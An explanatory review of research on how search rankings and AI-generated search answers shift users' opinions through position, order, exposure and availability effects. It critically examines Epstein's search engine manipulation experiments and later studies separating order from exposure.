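# How conversational AI search answers shift users' judgements through position, order and availability effects

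## From a list of links to one answer, and the biases involved

In conversational search, a user asks a system for information in ordinary language and gets a composed answer, usually with the chance to ask a follow-up. Spoken conversational search does this entirely through sound, as with a smart speaker. In the older form of search, an engine returns a page of about ten ranked links, and the user opens some of them and works out an answer.

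Google now offers both lists of links and AI answers. Above many of its lists it shows an AI Overview, a summary of several sources written by a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to generate new text). Google says AI Overviews have more than 2.5 billion users (Fortune, 2026). Its chat version of search, AI Mode, has over a billion monthly users (Mohan, 2026, *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.*). Google's chief executive said the company had recently joined AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single search experience (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Most searches still happen outside AI Mode, which made up 6.8% of searches in October data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb (Goodwin, 2026, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*).

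People tend to give most weight to what comes first and to judge by what comes easily to mind. A single composed answer might strengthen both of these cognitive biases, which are systematic tendencies in thinking that can lead to errors of judgement.

### One question, four replies

*This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) used the question "Is obesity a disease?" as one of five debated topics in a search experiment. The researchers chose the topics by surveying 100 people on 18 candidates and keeping only those on which opinion leaned clearly to neither side and most people held a mild view. Someone who asks a search system today whether obesity is a disease may get any of four kinds of reply.

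| Format | What the user sees or hears | How the user can compare views | How the user can go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten links | Titles, web addresses and short extracts, some for "yes" and some for "no" | Side by side, before opening anything | The list stays on the screen, ready for another choice |
| Links under an AI summary | A short composed answer with source links, then the list | As with ten links, but only after passing the summary | Summary and list both stay on the screen |
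| Chat reply | One text, with or without source links | Within the text, or by opening sources and asking again | By scrolling up through the conversation |
| Spoken reply | A few sentences, in a fixed order | From memory | By asking the system to repeat itself |

Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) measured some of these differences in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*. In September 2025 they ran 4,706 queries through Google's ordinary search and five systems that generate answers, including AI Overviews, Perplexity and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. For a separate set of questions that allow only "yes", "no" or a mixed answer, they used a language model to label each reply. All ten links had the same label in only 16% of cases, so a reader of the list can usually see some disagreement. Of the generated answers, 55% said yes, 19% said no and 26% were mixed.

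That contrast partly results from how the labels were counted. Ten extracts are labelled separately, so their labels can differ, while a single generated answer gets only one. An answer labelled "mixed" may also describe a disagreement well. Still, about three quarters of the generated answers took one side.

The systems also gave different answers to the same question at different times, which a user who asks only once would not see. When the team repeated the questions five minutes later, between 9% and 27% of answers changed label, depending on the system, even with randomness turned down where the system allowed it. When asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, Google's AI Overview began its answer with "No", and five minutes later with "Yes".

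On average, the generated answers mentioned between 71% and 78% of the relevant concepts, compared with 78% for the ten links. The gap was wider on the queries where the systems agreed least, which were often vague or ambiguous. On those, the links covered 67%, AI Overviews 55% and GPT-4o with optional search 48%. Providers have since replaced several of these models, so the exact figures will have changed. On clear questions, at least, the generated answer seems to leave out little of the subject matter. However, it does the comparing of sources that users would do themselves with a list of links.

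### What people notice, open and believe

Experiments on search measure what people notice, what they open, and what they then believe. Eye-tracking cameras record what people look at, and click logs record what they open. Researchers measure changes in belief by asking for an opinion before and after the search. A result for one of these measures may not hold for another. For example, someone can click the top link and disagree with what it says. People can also take something from titles and extracts without clicking, as Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2024) point out in *Responsible Opinion Formation on Debated Topics in Web Search*, and a click log would not record this.

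The *position effect* is the tendency to look at, choose and trust an item more because of its place in a list or on a page. A page arguing that obesity is a disease will get more clicks at rank one than at rank six. The effect mostly concerns which results people notice and open, and Draws and colleagues stress that it doesn't explain what people do with those results afterwards.

An *order effect* is a change in a person's judgement caused only by the order in which they see the same items. For example, two people might read the same ten pages on obesity in opposite orders and form different opinions. One kind is *primacy*, where the first items have the most influence, so a searcher who starts with two pages that answer "yes" to a question leans towards yes after reading all ten. The other is *recency*, where the last items have the most influence, so the same searcher leans towards whatever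 the tenth page argued.

The *exposure effect* is a shift towards the view presented in most of the items a person has read, whatever their order. If eight of the ten pages support a yes answer, the reader shifts towards yes. On a real results page, this is hard to distinguish from an order effect because the majority view often fills the top ranks too.

*Anchoring* means adjusting too little from the first figure or statement one is given. Suppose the first search result gives a country's adult obesity rate as 60%, and later results give it as 30%. An anchored searcher would guess 50%. Anchoring closely resembles primacy, and studies of search often don't distinguish between them.

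The *availability heuristic* is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made it famous with experiments in the 1970s. A searcher who has just read three vivid accounts of heart attacks will probably overestimate how many people with obesity have a heart attack.

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek, read and trust information that supports one's existing beliefs. It can start with the query, as when a sceptic types "why obesity is not a disease", and continue when the sceptic opens only the results that agree.

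### How much of this search researchers have studied

*Cognitive Biases in Search* (Azzopardi, 2021) is the widest survey. Psychologists have named over 180 biases and effects. Azzopardi found 35 papers that tested any of them quantitatively in search, and sorted the papers under fourteen headings, by subject (health, politics, general web search) and by step of the search (writing a query, examining the list, judging items, and feeling satisfied or not at the end).

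The list also includes framing effects, where the same information leads to different decisions depending on its presentation, and bandwagon effects, where people adopt an opinion because others hold it. Another effect on the list, that of the number of results shown, is clearly relevant to single answers. Oulasvirta and colleagues asked people to choose one result from either six or twenty-four, and those given six were more satisfied and more confident in their choice. Requiring people to choose exactly one result makes the experiment rather artificial, but the direction of the effect is still informative.

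The evidence on order effects is mixed. On health questions, Lau and Coiera found that the first result had the most influence on people's final answers and the last had little or the least, while Abualsaud and Smucker found the reverse. Azzopardi suggests that primacy may dominate when people look at a few results and recency when they work through many. The evidence on confirmation bias is also mixed. Knobloch-Westerwick and colleagues found that searchers spent less time on articles that conflicted with their views, but Kattenbeck and Elsweiler found that prior beliefs made little difference to how credible people rated a result.

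These results may also not hold outside the experiments. Participants often have no stake in the answer, and a person newly diagnosed with diabetes will search very differently from a paid volunteer who wants to finish and collect the fee. Some studies didn't let people enter their own queries, so they could not look for opposing views. Some apparent errors may be misunderstandings. For example, a participant who says that cinnamon helps with diabetes might mean only that it can replace sugar. More hopefully, people who issued more queries and inspected more items gave more accurate answers.

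The review also predates generated answers in the mainstream search engines. Almost everything in it comes from lists.

### Why trusting the top result is often sensible

Not all of these tendencies are failures. Search engines try to put the most relevant pages first, and over the years they have become good at it. Azzopardi describes an argument by Pan and colleagues that taking the first result is therefore a sensible shortcut, because people learn from experience that the top link is usually good enough, and trusting it saves them time.

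If that is right, the trust should weaken when the ranking gets worse, and Keane and colleagues found that it does. When they lowered the relevance of the top results, people clicked on those results less, so people were not simply clicking whatever came first. However, Wu and colleagues found in search logs that the tenth link on a page gets more clicks than the ninth, and the eleventh, which opens the next page, gets more than either. If people only weighed likely benefit against effort, clicks should keep falling down the list. Wu and colleagues attribute these increases to primacy and recency.

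The shortcut of trusting high-ranked pages works best on questions with a settled answer, such as "Who invented Java?", where the first credible page is enough. On a question like "Is obesity a disease?", a high rank shows at most that a page is relevant, and a relevant page can argue either side. Users make a mistake when their justified trust in the engine's relevance ranking leads them to trust the top page's opinion.

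### Why a single answer might make things worse

Several researchers suspect that voice-only and generated answers magnify these biases. Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Detecting and Mitigating Cognitive Bias in Spoken Conversational Search*, suggest that a listener may take in only the first few sentences and draw conclusions from them. Rieger and colleagues think that over-reliance and cognitive biases may become more common as chat systems require even less effort than a list does. Liu and Azzopardi (2024), in *Search under Uncertainty*, warn that replies customised to a user could trigger and reinforce that user's existing biases. These claims are reasonable but remain conjectures.

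The simplest mechanism is that a single answer presents fewer items than a list. Lower-ranked pages in a list lose some readers because of their position, but with a single answer they may never reach the user at all. According to research reviewed in *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), direct answers on a results page raise satisfaction and draw attention but discourage further exploration, even when the links are still there. An AI summary above the links may have the same effect. However, someone who would have opened only the top link might learn more about the other side from a summary that covers both.

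A reader can start with the fourth link or jump to the end of an article, but a listener can't skip around, so everyone who gets the same spoken answer hears the same sentence first. That could make order effects more uniform across people, but they could still favour either the first sentence or the last, which is freshest in memory when the answer ends. Users can skim chat text, but comparing two replies is harder because they have to scroll back and find the relevant parts. *The Keyhole Effect* (2026), which is about chat tools for data analysis rather than search, argues that early fluent explanations become anchors in this setting, and that scrolling makes it hard to weigh later evidence against them.

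Missing sources could also affect users' judgements. In a list of links, the web address shows whether a page on obesity comes from a health ministry or from a company selling diet pills, so readers can decide how far to trust it. A spoken answer doesn't give them this information unless the system reads the source names aloud. Chat systems vary widely in how many links they provide. In tests by Kirsten and colleagues, AI Overviews gave a median of nine links per query, while GPT-4o with optional search gave a median of zero. Links only help people who follow them, and *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that users may not look any further into an answer that fits what they already believe.

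The last mechanism is the prose itself. Ten extracts in ten different styles make it fairly obvious that different people wrote them and might disagree, while one smooth text hides this. There is some direct evidence that the format matters. *The Decision to Verify* cites Anderl and colleagues, who found that people consider information more credible, and are worse at spotting inaccuracies in it, when it comes in a conversation rather than in static text such as a Wikipedia article. Rieger and colleagues use two terms from interface design to describe the choice between these formats. A "seamless" design aims at ease and simplicity, while a "seamful" one leaves complexity and inconsistency visible, deliberately in the case of interface design and more or less by accident in a list of links.

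Follow-up questions in chat could counter these biases, since a user can ask for the best case on the other side in a single sentence, though many users may not do so. Mohan reports that the average AI Mode query is three times as long as a traditional search query, and a longer question has more room for the asker's own assumptions. Confirmation bias could therefore shape the exchange before the system answers.

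## Ranked search results and undecided voters: the search engine manipulation experiments

The psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson made the best-known attempt to measure whether search rankings change what people think. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reported that biased rankings could shift the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, which they named the *search engine manipulation effect*. The effect is real, but the headline numbers are easy to misread. *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), Epstein's written testimony to a US Senate committee, reprinted the paper in full.

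### The mock search engine

To find undecided voters, Epstein and Robertson used a foreign election. For their first three experiments, they recruited 306 people in San Diego and asked them about the 2010 race for prime minister of Australia between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. Participants rated their familiarity with the candidates at an average of 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

Participants first read a short biography of each candidate, rated how much they liked and trusted each one, and said who they would vote for if the election were held that day. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates on Kadoodle, a mock search engine that worked much like Google. It had five pages of results, with six per page, and every result opened a copy of a real web page. After searching, participants answered the same questions again.

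All participants could read the same 30 web pages, and only the order differed. Independent raters had judged how far each page favoured either candidate. One randomly chosen group saw the most pro-Gillard pages at the top, neutral pages in the middle and pro-Abbott pages at the bottom. A second group saw the same list in reverse order, and a control group saw a ranking that favoured neither candidate.

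Each group in the first experiment had 34 people. Before the search, 31 of the 68 people in the two biased groups preferred the candidate their ranking favoured, and afterwards 46 did. Ratings of trust and liking also shifted towards the favoured candidate.

### Hiding the bias behind one result

A quarter of the people in those biased groups showed some awareness of the slant. In the second experiment, Epstein and Robertson tried to hide it by swapping the results at ranks 4 and 27, so that one of the six results on the first page favoured the other candidate. The share who noticed fell to 15%, though a drop that small could be due to chance in groups of this size. In the third experiment, they swapped ranks 3 and 28, and nobody showed awareness of the slant. Support for the favoured candidate still rose from 30 people to 41.

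A fourth experiment used the same rank-3 mask with 2,100 Americans recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of the 1,400 people in the biased groups, 8.6% noticed the bias, and the number who supported the favoured candidate rose from 701 to 961.

The researchers measured awareness indirectly. They asked whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" participants, and counted as aware only those who said yes and then wrote something like "biased" or "skewed". A direct question about bias might have suggested the idea to them. Epstein and Robertson accept that their method probably missed some people, and someone can notice a slant without being bothered by it. The third experiment therefore shows only that nobody complained about the bias, and some participants may still have noticed it. Even so, one opposing result near the top seems to make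 a one-sided page look much fairer than it is.

### Voters who knew the candidates

The fifth experiment took place during India's 2014 parliamentary election campaign. Epstein and Robertson recruited 2,150 undecided voters who had not yet voted, and showed each of them search rankings that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. There was no neutral control group. These voters knew the candidates well, with average familiarity between 7.7 and 8.5 out of 10, and the rankings moved them much less than they had moved participants in the earlier experiments. The number who preferred the candidate their rankings favoured rose from 728 to 805.

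### Opinions other than votes

Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, repeated the design with three questions unrelated to candidates: whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking (fracturing rock to extract oil and gas) is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. They collected the data in March 2016 from 1,137 Americans on Mechanical Turk. Only people who said they had no strong beliefs about the topic could take part.

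Participants read about 100 words on each side of an issue and then searched on Kadoodle. The results favoured one side or the other, or alternated between them in the control group. On AI, the number who chose the favoured view rose from 124 to 155 out of 246. On fracking it rose from 136 to 178 out of 286, and on sexual orientation from 135 to 159 out of 252. This time no mask was used to hide the bias, and between 29% and 50% of people in the biased groups noticed it.

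These totals combine shifts of unequal size. On an 11-point scale, results in favour of fracking moved people 0.7 points towards it, while results against it moved them 1.76 points away. But the control group, who saw a balanced list, also moved about 0.7 points against fracking, so some of the shift against it must have come from what the pages said rather than their order.

Epstein and Li suggest that biased results might change opinions on perhaps any topic where people lack a strong view, but three topics are thin support for that claim. They also cite 15 works as full or partial replications of the effect, but Epstein is an author of eight, one of which is about Twitter messages. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017), a large replication with outside co-authors, did reproduce the effect in experiments with 3,600 people from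 39 countries.

### How to read vote manipulation power

The group reports its results as *vote manipulation power*, or VMP. This is the percentage increase in the number of people who prefer the favoured candidate. If x people in the biased groups preferred that candidate before the search and x′ people did afterwards, then:

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

Suppose that 50 of 100 people prefer a candidate before searching, and 72 do afterwards. The candidate has gained 22 supporters on top of the original 50, so VMP is 22/50, or 44%, but the net shift is only 22 people in 100. Someone who hears "44%" will probably think that nearly half the voters changed their minds. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, a later study by the same group, reported a similar VMP of 44.1% in an ordinary search condition.

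When a two-way race starts level, vote manipulation power (VMP) equals the lead that the ranking creates among the people who saw it, because every switch adds a vote to one side and takes one from the other. A VMP of 44% therefore moves the candidate from a 50–50 tie to a 72–28 split, a lead of 44 points.

Epstein and Robertson use VMP in this way to estimate W, the largest winning margin that a search company could overturn:

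W = i × u × VMP

Here i is the share of voters who are online and u is the share of those who are undecided. If 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and VMP is 25%, then W is 2% of the vote.

VMP also depends heavily on the starting point. If a candidate went from 10 supporters to 32, the same 22 people would give a VMP of 220%. The net change per 100 people is easier to compare across experiments, and the published counts are enough to work it out. (Epstein and Li drop the word "vote" and call their measure manipulation power, but the formula is the same.)

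| Experiment | People in biased groups | VMP | Net change per 100 people | Showed awareness of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no mask | 68 | 48.4% | 22 | 25% |
| San Diego, opposing result at rank 4 | 68 | 63.3% | 28 | 15% |
| San Diego, opposing result at rank 3 | 68 | 36.7% | 16 | 0% |
| US online, opposing result at rank 3 | 1,400 | 37.1% | 19 | 8.6% |
| India, 2014 election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 4 | 0.5% |
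| Artificial intelligence | 246 | 25.0% | 13 | 38.2% |
| Fracking | 286 | 30.9% | 15 | 50.3% |
| Sexual orientation | 252 | 17.8% | 10 | 28.6% |

The three San Diego experiments were too small for the differences between them to mean much. The large online experiment is the best guide to how a ranking can affect people who know almost nothing about the candidates. In that experiment, the ranking shifted the preferences of about one person in five.

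### Why the top result persuades

The search engine manipulation effect tends to be larger than other list effects. Epstein thinks this is because everyday searches train people to trust the top result. People who look up simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, find the right answer at the top day after day. When they later search for the best candidate, they still trust the top result, even though that question has no single right answer.

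Epstein, Michael Lothringer and Vanessa Zankich tested whether people who learn to trust the top search result are more easily swayed by biased rankings, in an experiment reprinted in *America's Digital Shield*. They had 551 Americans use the Kadoodle search engine to answer five factual questions, such as "What is the capital of Lesotho?" For one group, the answer was always in the first result. For the other, it could be anywhere except the first two results. Both groups then did a standard ranking experiment on the 2015 British election. Vote manipulation power (VMP) was 34.6% in the group that had always found the answer in the first result and 17.1% in the other.

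This support may be weaker than it looks, because the comparison covers only people who got all five training questions right. That kept 255 of the 312 people in the first group but only 100 of the 239 in the second, where the answers were harder to find. Those left in the second group may already have been more careful searchers. They later searched for longer and opened more results, which could be because of the training or because less careful people had been excluded.

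The claim about daily habits is also less well supported than it sounds. Epstein and Li write that about 86% of searches are for simple facts. That figure comes from a list of the 100 most common search terms, and it includes searches like "news" or "speed test" by people who were just looking for a website.

### Objections and replies

In the most detailed criticism of VMP, *Watching the watchers*, written for the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig objects that the measure adds together the shifts towards every candidate, when a real manipulator would favour only one. She recalculates the Indian result as a share of all participants and gets between 2% and 4%, depending on the candidate. She still considers an effect of this size important in close two-party elections like those in the US, but less worrying in European countries with many parties.

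Zweig is right that VMP is not a share of voters, and Epstein and Robertson encourage that misreading by describing it as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. But her explanation is slightly wrong. VMP adds up the original supporters as well as the new ones, so it works as an average over the candidates. It looks large because its denominator includes only the original supporters.

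She also complains that the analysis ignores the control groups. In the large US experiment, this matters little. The pro-Gillard ranking gained her about 25 people in 100 and the pro-Abbott ranking gained him about 13, but the control group also drifted towards Gillard by about 6 in 100. After adjusting for that drift, each ranking moved 18 or 19 people in 100.

Zweig's strongest point is about two numbers that Epstein often repeats, 20% and 80%. She traces the 20% to the Indian study, where VMP was 10.6%. Epstein and Robertson raised it to 19.8% by excluding 56 people who had turned away from the favoured candidate, reasoning that a search company could recognise such people and not show them the biased ranking. A company might be able to do that, but excluding the people on whom it backfired makes any manipulation look stronger.

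The 80% figure is the highest found in a search through many subgroups. It comes from moderate Republicans in the large US experiment, although Zweig attributes it to the Indian study. Its margin of error runs from 62.5% to 97.5%, which implies that only about 20 of these Republicans favoured the candidate at the start. If researchers look at enough small groups, some will show a very large effect by chance. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a recent paper from the same research group, still says that biased results can shift the preferences of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters".

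In *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) reply to the critics but don't address Zweig's arithmetic. They note that her article was not peer reviewed, and argue that the experiments may understate the real effect because participants searched only once.

Another objection is that most participants knew almost nothing about the candidates, so any information might have swayed them. The group's data largely support this. In the large US experiment, VMP was 38.7% among people with low familiarity and 19.3% among those with high familiarity. When Epstein and colleagues tested undecided voters on Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in May 2016, VMP after a single search was 11.5%, about the same as in India. They answer that campaigns compete hardest for undecided voters, many of whom know surprisingly little. That is a fair reply for search in general, since people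 often search because they don't know much about a subject.

The experiments also measured opinions minutes after the search, so they do not show how long the shift lasts. In the Clinton and Trump experiment, Epstein and colleagues asked one set of participants to search three times, with rankings that favoured the same candidate each time. VMP was 14.3% after the first search, 20.2% after the second and 22.6% after the third. The three searches took about 19 minutes in total, however, so the effect could still fade before polling day.

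In a real campaign, voters also hear from friends, newspapers, advertisements and the candidates themselves. Epstein and colleagues cite Srinivasan, who argued in the *Washington Post* in 2019 that these other sources could easily outweigh a biased ranking. They usually reply that a candidate can respond to a rival's advertisement but not to a search engine's ranking. That is true, but it doesn't show how much of the ranking's effect would remain in a real campaign. The Indian experiment, which comes closest to testing this, found the smallest effect.

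None of the experiments show that Google's real rankings favour anyone. Epstein nevertheless wrote in ProMarket that Google has likely been determining the outcomes of more than 25% of the world's national elections. He seems to base this figure on the share of national elections won by margins under 3%, which is nearly a quarter. For his claim to be true, Google's results would have to consistently favour one side in each of those elections, and the effect would have to last until people voted.

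Oddly, people who noticed the bias shifted further than those who didn't. In the large US experiment, VMP was 45.0% among the 120 people who noticed and 36.3% among the rest. Epstein and Robertson suggest that people trust rankings so much that they take a visible slant as proof that the favoured candidate is better. But the margins of error overlap, and people who noticed may have read more of the results. In India the gap was larger, 33.3% against 10.5%, but only ten people noticed, so one or two changed votes would be enough to produce it. It is safer to conclude that noticing the bias did not protect people from it.

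### Rank and reading change together

These experiments can't show why the rankings influenced participants. When pro-Gillard pages fill the top of the list, participants see them first and may trust them more because of their rank. They also read more of these pages, because people spend most of their time on the first page of results. Epstein and colleagues attribute the effect largely to order, but exposure might also explain it. Someone who read five pro-Gillard pages and one pro-Abbott page might have shifted just as far after reading them in the opposite order.

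Draws and colleagues designed their experiment on debated topics to separate the effect of order from the effect of exposure. In a system that gives a single answer, the side presented first matters if order shifts users' judgements, and the share of the answer given to each side matters if exposure does.

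## Whether order or one-sided reading changes minds: a test with balanced results

To separate the effect of order from that of exposure, Draws and colleagues gave every participant ten search results, five on each side of a debated question, and varied only the ranking. Some participants saw the two sides mixed together, while others saw all five results for one side above all five for the other. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any data.

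### How a balanced list separates the two effects

In the election experiments, people read most about the side that appeared first. On a balanced page, someone who reads everything still sees one side first but reads equally about both.

Draws and colleagues used results that raters had scored from −3 (strongly opposing) to +3 (strongly supporting). In one version of their most biased ranking, the scores from top to bottom were −2, −2, −2, −1, −1, +1, +1, +2, +2, +2. These add up to zero, so a reader who reads all ten and weighs them equally has no reason to shift towards either side.

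If the reader gives the second result half the weight of the first, the third result a third of the weight, and so on, the weighted average is about −1.1, which clearly favours the opposing side. The least biased ranking contained the same ten scores in a mixed order, and with the same weights its average is only −0.07. So if order alone changes minds, the biased ranking should move people more than the mixed one does, even if they read everything.

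If exposure changes minds instead, rank matters only because it affects which pages people open. Someone who opens just the top three pages of the biased list reads only one side, while a person who opens all ten should reach the same opinion whatever the order.

### What happened to opinions

Draws and colleagues recruited 391 people online and kept 364 after exclusions. Each participant got one of five topics, on which they had only a mild opinion or none. The topics were whether obesity is a disease, whether zoos should exist, whether social networking sites are good for society, whether mobile phone radiation is safe and whether governments should ban bottled water. Participants rated their opinion on a seven-point scale, explored the results for at least two minutes, and rated it again. The three rankings had little, moderate or extreme bias, and half of the lists favoured one side of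 the topic and half the other.

After searching, 70% of participants had moved at least one point, and the average change was 1.06 points. But the size of the change hardly differed between the three rankings. A Bayesian analysis found the data 8.6 times as likely if ranking had no effect on this as if it had one. Participants also rated the three lists as equally diverse, so people who saw five results in a row from one side didn't seem to notice.

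Participants did move more towards support when supporting pages made up a larger share of those they opened, with a correlation of 0.34 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Draws and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and it can't show which came first. Someone persuaded by one supporting page might go on to open more of them, and the researchers didn't record the order of clicks. Confirmation bias is an unlikely explanation, because participants' initial leanings didn't predict which side they opened.

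### The ranking may have worked after all

A serious weakness of the main test is that it measured the size of each change but ignored its direction. Suppose a mixed list moves 50 people one point towards yes and 50 people one point towards no, while a biased list moves all 100 one point towards yes. The average size of the change is one point in both cases, although only the biased list moves the group's average towards yes.

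Draws and colleagues originally planned to use signed changes. They dropped this measure because half their lists favoured each side, so shifts in opposite directions would have cancelled out. They could have avoided this by counting every shift towards the favoured side as positive. Their paper gives the signed averages separately for each kind of list, and these look quite different from the main result.

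| Ranking bias | Supporting share of pages opened: supporting side first | Supporting share of pages opened: opposing side first | Opinion change: supporting side first | Opinion change: opposing side first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 53% | 49% | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Moderate | 66% | 44% | +0.21 | +0.04 |
| Extreme | 74% | 32% | +0.50 | −0.17 |

(Positive numbers are shifts towards the supporting side. With little or moderate bias, the favoured side was only somewhat more prominent near the top.)

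With extreme bias, the two groups ended up 0.67 points apart, about half a standard deviation. If ranking had no effect, a gap this large would appear by chance in about one in a hundred studies. This result is suggestive but not conclusive, because the test was also unplanned and would have missed the stricter threshold the researchers set for their planned tests. Still, judging by these data, the ranking probably did move opinions. The study therefore conflicts with the election experiments less than its title, *This Is Not What We Ordered*, implies.

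Exposure could explain most of this gap, leaving little for order to explain. A rough calculation from the correlation of 0.34 and the spread of the data suggests that the difference in what people opened would alone produce a gap of about 0.55 points, although the margins of error are wide.

The most direct test of order comes from the 77 participants who read equal numbers of pages from each side. Draws and colleagues found no difference between those whose lists favoured support and those whose lists favoured opposition. The exposure explanation predicts this result, but a group of 77 could reliably reveal only a large difference, of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more. These participants had also chosen to read both sides, so they may have been unusually careful.

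### How far to trust the null result

Draws and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a moderate effect, so they could easily have missed a small one. Although the study used five topics, its result is mostly about obesity. Participants had to hold mild views on their topic, and as a result the topic was obesity for 209 of the 364 and zoos for only 9.

People also spent an average of only 3.3 minutes on the results and opened 2.3 pages, so order had little chance to affect their views. No control group answered the question twice without searching, so some of the changes may just be people answering slightly differently the second time. *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023) reports average absolute changes of 1.0 to 1.3 points among people with strong opinions, so changes of about a point seem common even among people who should be hard to persuade.

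Several differences could explain why the election experiments found clearer effects. On Epstein and Robertson's mock search engine, readers of a biased list had to go past the first page to find much support for the other candidate. In this test, results for the other side started at rank six on the same page, and people could see their titles and extracts without clicking. Participants also opened low-ranked results unusually often. About 15% opened the tenth result, compared with around 3% in earlier research, perhaps because they had to spend two minutes on the task. These differences would make reading more balanced and so weaken an exposure effect.

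Prior knowledge may also matter, since most people have heard something about obesity, while few Americans knew the Australian candidates. Draws and colleagues suggest that their balanced lists were too weak a manipulation to produce the search engine manipulation effect. Draws still called the mechanisms behind the effect unclear in his dissertation, *Understanding Viewpoint Biases in Web Search Results* (2023).

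### Health searches with a right answer

*Do People Experience Cognitive Biases while Searching for Information?* (Lau and Coiera, 2007) reports two earlier studies that tested order in a more natural setting. One analysed 400 searches by 75 doctors and nurses answering clinical questions. The other analysed 303 searches by 211 students answering consumer health questions, such as whether vitamin C supplements help prevent colds. Participants chose which pages to open and answered each question before and after searching.

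The researchers classified a page as pointing to the right answer if people who opened it were more likely to finish with the right answer, and to the wrong answer otherwise. They then checked how often people's final answers agreed with the pages they had opened first, last or in between.

Students' final answers agreed with the first page 92.4% of the time, with middle pages 89.5% and with the last page 83.8%. This looks like a primacy effect, which conflicts with the obesity study, where there was no order effect. Among clinicians, however, the figures were 75.3%, 72.8% and 73.5%, which is no real difference.

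The two studies don't compare well on exposure, because Lau and Coiera define it as time spent on a page, not the share of views read. More time didn't always bring more influence. Students agreed most with pages they had read for a moderate time (92.8%), less with those they had read longest (88.1%) and least with those they had read most briefly (81.7%). Clinicians showed no clear pattern.

Prior belief had the strongest effect. Of the students who were right before searching, 94% were right afterwards, compared with 62% of those who started out wrong. For clinicians, the figures were 78% and 55%. Lau and Coiera call this anchoring, but it isn't necessarily a bias. Even rational searchers would show some difference, because someone with good reasons for a correct answer should be harder to mislead than someone who guessed. This finding doesn't contradict the obesity study, which excluded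 people with strong views.

The order result has a similar problem, because people chose their own pages and may have opened the most convincing one first. Draws and colleagues, by contrast, assigned rankings at random. Coiera and Lau later designed a search interface that removed the order effect. Abualsaud and Smucker (2019) report in *Exposure and Order Effects of Misinformation on Health Search Decisions* that people's answers were not significantly more accurate with it, so order may not have been causing many mistakes.

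### Changing the share directly

The strongest evidence for exposure comes from an experiment that varied both the share of correct results and their rank. In *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) asked 60 students whether ten medical treatments work, for example whether melatonin helps with jet lag. Each list of search results had either eight or two correct results out of ten, and the first correct result was at rank one or three.

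Without any search results, students gave the right answer 43% of the time. Accuracy rose to 65% with eight correct results and fell to 23% with two, so a mostly wrong list was worse than no list. Rank had a much smaller effect. When most results were correct, accuracy was 70% with a correct result at the top and 59% when the top two were wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. When most were wrong, accuracy was 23% either way.

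This comparison somewhat unfairly favours exposure, because going from two correct results to eight is a much bigger change than moving one result down two places. But even the small effect of rank might be due to exposure. Abualsaud and Smucker reanalysed the click records and found that, in lists where most results were correct, moving the first correct result from rank one to rank three reduced the average time on correct pages from 87 to 67 seconds.

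Their reanalysis also gives some support to an order effect, though in the opposite direction from the one among students in Lau and Coiera's study. Among people who opened one wrong page and then one correct page, 56% answered correctly, compared with 28% of those who opened a correct page and then a wrong one. Both groups opened the same mix of pages, so this looks like a recency effect. But the groups contained only 16 and 18 searches, and people may stop searching once they find a page they believe. The last page would then match their answer even if coming last gave it no extra influence.

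### People who already have an opinion

A larger study of people with existing views gives less support to exposure as an explanation. In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (Wang and Liu, 2024), 1,321 participants carried out three searches in a row on topics such as zoos and school uniforms. Some result lists were balanced overall but put the results that agreed with the participant first. Others filled the top six places with agreeing results.

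These lists changed what people read. In the first search, 93% of people with a mixed list opened pages from both sides, compared with 67% when agreeing results came first and 27% when they filled the top six places. Yet opinions changed by similar amounts however many of the three searches were biased. On average, people became about 0.8 points less extreme, nearly all of it after the first search.

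If opinions always followed the balance of views people read, those who read mostly their own side should have become more extreme. The study may have missed this effect because Wang and Liu combined the two kinds of biased list when they compared opinion changes, most sessions included at least one balanced search, and many participants started near the end of the scale, with little room to become more extreme. Even so, the evidence that exposure changes opinions is good only for people without firm views.

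### What this implies for generated answers

Nobody in these experiments saw a generated answer, so applying the results to such answers is an inference. People with a list of results can choose to read the other side, but people who read only a generated answer see only the mix of arguments it contains, such as four for one side and one for the other. A one-sided answer could therefore change opinions through exposure even if the order of its sentences had no effect.

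In an experiment with 2,004 people, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that people who saw an AI summary moved towards its position, compared with people who saw none. This fits the inference but can't rule out order, because a summary above the results is also the first thing people read. *First Impressions* (2026) did find an order effect. AI summaries influenced ratings more when people read them before user reviews than after. For spoken answers, *Towards Investigating Biases in Spoken Conversational Search* (2024) describes testing both effects as an open challenge.

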